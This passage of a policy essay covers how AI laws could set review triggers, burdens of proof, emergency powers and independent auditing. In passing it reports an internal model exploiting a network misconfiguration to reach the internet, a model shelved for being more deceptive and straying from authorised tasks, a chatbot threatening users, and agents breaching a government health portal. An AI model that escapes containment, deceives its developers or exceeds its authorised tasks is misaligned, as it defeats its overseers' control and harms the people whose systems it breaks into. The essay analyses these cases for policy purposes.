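The timetable is also tight. The legislative session starts in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, which leaves less than three months before the first limits are supposed to apply. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have a year ago, for fear that the state would implement it badly. That is still a fair worry, because an agency that controls the pace of research could hold back useful work or let through something dangerous. The damage would be limited if the agency could only change a definition and got the number wrong.

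### A complete review trigger

None of these laws contains a trigger that specifies every step from the warning to the response. The table gives an invented example of such a trigger, for a state where developers whose models anyone can download have so far only had to publish a safety report.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No downloadable model can take over a well-secured company network on its own. |
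| Indicator | The strongest such model makes ten attempts on a secret test network, with good tools and a large token budget. |
| Level | It completes one takeover, or half the steps on average. |
| Who measures | A public testing institute runs the test every three months. |
| Deadline | The institute publishes the result within 30 days. The state's AI office then has 180 days to issue a new rule or explain in writing why the assumption still holds. |
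| Default if nobody acts | Any company that spends over $100 million a year on AI research must have outsiders test its new models before it releases them for download. This duty lasts 18 months unless the legislature renews it. |

Downloadable models are a convenient example because the institute can test them without anyone's permission. They are also the strongest case for acting early, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

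The level is deliberately low. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of completing at least one takeover in ten attempts, and an 88% chance over two rounds of testing. Counting completed steps is another way to catch a model that is getting close to completing a takeover. Some alarms will be false, but the office can cancel a false alarm by publishing its reasons.

In the worst case, a model crosses the level just after one test and the default takes effect about ten months later. At METR's middle rate, task length would grow about fivefold in that time, so the level has to be set low enough to allow for that growth. If ten months is too long, the state can shorten the 180 days more easily than it can improve the test.

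The trigger also needs a rule for when the measurement fails. If the institute misses two tests in a row, or the network becomes too easy to tell strong models apart, the state should treat the level as crossed. Otherwise, cutting the institute's budget could quietly disable the trigger.

Legislatures have long passed laws that take effect when an official finds a certain fact. In 1892 the US Supreme Court upheld a tariff that depended on the president's findings about how other countries taxed American goods. State constitutions have their own limits on delegation, but here the legislature would write the default duty itself, and the institute would only report whether a condition had been met.

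### Uncertainty, gaming and capture

Companies object that planning is difficult when rules change. A developer might spend months on a training run and find halfway through that a new threshold applies. The usual answer is to give notice or to exempt runs that have already started. But an exempted run may well be the most capable one in the world, and exempting it from all new duties would leave out a system the new rules were meant to cover. It would be better to waive only the duties the developer can no longer meet, such as those that apply before training, and still require tests before release.

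Companies can also game a trigger they know about. They could hold back effort in tests, train just below a threshold, or classify computing power in whichever way looks best. A secret test run by outsiders prevents some of this, as does using two indicators that are hard to push down together, such as test results and spending. Keeping the whole trigger secret would prevent more gaming, but companies could not prepare for it, and the public could not tell whether the agency had failed to act after the trigger was met.

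Capture is harder to prevent, because every review gives companies another chance to argue for weaker rules, and they usually know more than the reviewers. The EU reopened its AI Act long before the evaluation due in 2029, and the amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed several duties, including incident reporting for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act 2026* (Karray, 2026) reports that this duty moved from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models stayed in force. The Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready, so the delay does not prove capture, but it shows that a review can weaken a law.

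The most common failure is probably a review that changes nothing, though sometimes that is the right result. To tell the difference, a legislature could require reviewers who recommend no change to state what evidence would have led them to recommend one. The next reviewers would then have a standard written before the new evidence arrived, and would have to explain why if they abandoned it.

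## Who must show that the rules no longer suffice, and who acts on the signal?

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome of a review depends on who has to prove what. Suppose tests leave a 25% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer can release it if the regulator must show that the model is probably dangerous, but not if the developer must show that the chance of danger is below 1%. Test results are least clear when a model is near a threshold, so the burden of proof can matter more than another round of testing.

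### The case for waiting

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, 17 researchers published the best-known case for a demanding standard, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy", and warned that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They also wanted an early-warning system and a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular ability or a documented harm, to policy responses.

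Much of their case rests on marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, takes a harder line. Its *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk relative to existing computer systems.

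Marginal risk is worth measuring, but the result depends on the baseline. If "existing computer systems" includes last year's models, each new release may add too little risk to justify a law. The total risk can then grow unnoticed, as it does when a regulator compares each model's test score only with the previous model's. A fixed baseline, such as a search engine without an AI model, avoids this problem.

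Lawmakers who act early may also regulate the wrong thing. Leicht's *A Moving Target* uses the EU's AI Act as its main example. After the Act's drafters added compute thresholds and pre-release duties to deal with general-purpose models, developers began to get better results by letting models compute for longer in use, which required further adjustments in the code of practice. Leicht adds that within a year, SB 1047's compute thresholds would no longer have reliably identified the frontier.

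This is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute that is hard to amend, but a weaker one against having a statute at all. Europe could use the code of practice to adjust its rules only because the Act already existed. Leicht supports transparency rules and more government expertise rather than inaction, and concedes that by the time real-world effects confirm that a kind of AI needs regulating, it may be too late.

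### Evidence that nobody has to produce

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence needed to meet it from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and often nobody can make them share it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an internal memo can lose them a lawsuit.

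The paper compares some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. It also points out that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that their article didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies disputed a large body of evidence that smoking kills, whereas in 2024 there was little direct evidence of catastrophic harm from AI.

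Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, while process regulation governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. They list 15 process duties that would produce evidence about AI, such as registering models, documenting security and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine in full and five in part, and the UK had one, its AI Security Institute.

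One objection is that paperwork is a burden and the information might be used to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the biggest developers had already promised to do much of this, and that evidence is supposed to influence legislators. Their reply is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for outside risk assessments if a regulator can delay a release until they are finished, because such a duty works much like a substantive limit.

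The two sides have moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, counts modelling, simulation and prediction as evidence alongside observed harm. By July 2025, many of the original 17 researchers were urging policymakers not to remain idle while evidence was scarce. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers to set up reporting that generates evidence.

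Both sides can therefore accept light duties on weak evidence and want stronger evidence for burdensome ones, which fits the earlier calculation comparing the costs of a needless review and a needless ban. They still disagree about what to do when a burdensome rule might be needed but the evidence is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". More disclosure eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because even an expensive study such as the biology trial can be inconclusive.

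### Putting the burden on developers

If-then commitments are one possible compromise. The AI newsletter Transformer argued in 2024 that people who sincerely want evidence-based rules should be willing to say what evidence would persuade them. That is fair, and supporters of a new rule should also say what evidence would persuade them to drop it.

Leicht doubts that legislatures will pass such rules. A condition that relies on a panel's judgement leaves companies uncertain, while a precise test score encourages them to game it. Legislators also get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years, and this problem is harder to solve than the gaming. California's response to the July attack suggests that legislators become interested after an incident, when they are more likely to want rules that apply at once.

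Another option is to make developers prove that their work is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of large training runs and, as the risks grow, submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already have to make such an argument, called a safety case. Some runs might eventually need government approval in advance. According to the paper, sharing a risk assessment would add little work because companies already plan these runs carefully.

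Making a convincing case for safety is hard. METR's reviewers, for example, thought Anthropic's August risk report fell well short of ruling out misalignment. If the law demanded proof of safety, perhaps no frontier developer could provide it, and the rule would amount to a ban. The standard could instead depend on what the developer wants to do. A company might need only modest evidence to test a model on an isolated network, more to let the model work on its own code, and much more to let anyone download it.

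### Britain's undefined test

Britain has left it to those who want new rules to show that they are needed. Its March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, and gave them five principles with no legal force. In February 2024 the government said it would consider binding rules for the most powerful models if existing measures were no longer adequate and voluntary ones would not work, but it said little about how to judge either condition.

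In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name the criteria, such as model performance or training compute, that would trigger a decision to legislate. It also asked for a quarterly report on whether models had met them. Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but has not introduced a bill to create them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in February 2026 that the government "will act where evidence shows further measures are needed", which leaves open what the evidence would have to show.

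Britain has a reasonable case for being cautious about regulating AI. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so strict British rules might deny people useful products without doing much to reduce the risk worldwide. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of the UK's approach, takes this concern seriously but concludes that frontier AI is powerful enough to need its own rules, overseen by a regulator that can adapt them.

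Pressure to legislate grew during 2026. In September the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) to ask whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" after the attack on Hugging Face. Ten days later *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

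In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Nobody can show that a rule allows too much risk until someone has set the acceptable level, so the other nine gaps are harder to argue about.

On November 29 the government's own AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed, though with a lot of uncertainty, that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also said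 that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although part of the rise may come from people looking harder for signs of AI.

The institute's warning reached Parliament in one day, but no law required the government to respond, and no rule changed as a result. Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent checks and AI that serves the public good. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants G20 countries to agree on safeguards at their summit in November 2027, and thinks common principles should come before a British AI bill. At METR's middle rate, the length of the software tasks that models can do would grow about sixfold before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that governments might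 have to start sooner.

### Australia's search for gaps

Australia began with a much stricter plan. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The most capable general-purpose models would have counted as high-risk whatever people used them for.

The following August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the proposed guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. It wanted the guardrails to apply only where existing laws could not deal with a harm and lawmakers could not write a rule that covered all technologies. The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied on existing law. It also set up an AI safety institute, whose work includes helping regulators find gaps.

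The commission's test is clearer than anything Britain has offered, because a lawyer could apply it to a particular harm. But it is much better at finding coverage gaps than strength or checking gaps. In June 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal. Breaking into computers was already a crime in Australia, so a search for uncovered harms might have found nothing wrong, even though that law did not require a developer to contain its agents during tests or to prove that it had.

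Neither Britain's statements nor Australia's plan named a test result, a number of incidents or a level of risk that would show existing law was insufficient. Both governments could therefore respond to almost any new evidence by saying they were still monitoring the situation.

### Companies that stopped, briefly

Developers can act on a signal faster than any government, and they sometimes did in 2026. In September, an internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in a network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

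Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI gave something up in both decisions, so they are evidence that a company can take its own tests seriously. But the pause covered only part of its training, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by November, so the decisions are little evidence of whether a company would stop for a year with no replacement ready and competitors still working. OpenAI also wrote the standards and ran the tests, so outsiders can't tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether an earlier model would have failed too.

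Anthropic has decided not to promise a long unilateral pause. Its earlier policies committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. The company cited the ambiguity of its thresholds and argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

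The argument has some force. If several companies are a few months apart, a pause by one of them delays dangerous models very little. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. A promise to pause if the main competitors do the same would avoid this problem, though somebody would have to check that they had all paused.

In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. Within six days they counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The signatures show that many people distrust the company, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous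 its models are.

The criticism is partly fair, because a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models became more capable. But withdrawing a promise is different from ignoring a signal to pause, and the old thresholds were so unclear that it is hard to say whether the earlier policy would have required a pause by now.

### Emergency powers

If companies might not stop on their own, governments need a way to make them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of Britain's ten gaps, and California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals don't yet define what event would justify using the power.

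One reason to keep the definition broad is that nobody listed an escape from a test environment among SB 53's reportable incidents before one happened. But an official with an undefined power must justify using it while the company's lawyers argue that nothing serious has occurred, and so may well wait for more evidence.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a law mainly for disasters such as floods and terrorist attacks, offers a better model. It counts a threat of damage as an emergency, so ministers can act before the damage occurs. They can make temporary regulations if the need is urgent and existing law "might be insufficiently effective". That is a low standard of proof, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

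An AI law could use the same combination. A regulator could suspend access to a model for two weeks on fairly weak evidence, such as a credible report that the model had attacked an outside network. To extend the suspension, the regulator would need stronger evidence, and the developer would have to hand over the records needed to look for it. A suspension would not stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

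### Who should measure?

These powers all depend on someone noticing the problem. Developers see the evidence first and know their models best, but they also lose money if a test goes badly. If California's allegations about OpenAI's July attack are true, the company missed the signs for weeks, which suggests that developers can overlook a problem even when they have no motive to hide it.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with no product to sell. It has built some of the best hacking tests and found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it can't make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. That could make it reluctant to publish a damaging result, and a developer with something to hide could refuse to take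 part. A legal right of access would help with both problems.

Governments may also struggle to hire enough experts, so Lorica considers private testing firms. These could repeat a failure from finance, where banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis, and many bad mortgage securities got top grades. Lorica prefers a model like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has tested products against safety standards for over a century. METR already has some employee-like access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic chose to grant it.

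How auditors are paid makes a large difference to how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Repeating an AI test is harder than repeating a chimney reading, but a regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

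Someone also needs access to models that are still in training. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Government agencies would have six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its views, so regulators would need to rotate them.

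The people who measure a risk don't have to be the ones who decide whether it is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how often a model breaks into a network, but has no special authority to say how many successful attacks a country should tolerate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that this decision belongs to a government that answers to Parliament.

It also warns that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee action when the developer's assessment of a model differs from the public one. A law could settle this in advance by applying the more worrying result until a third party has repeated the test. The developer would then have good reason to help the third party finish quickly.
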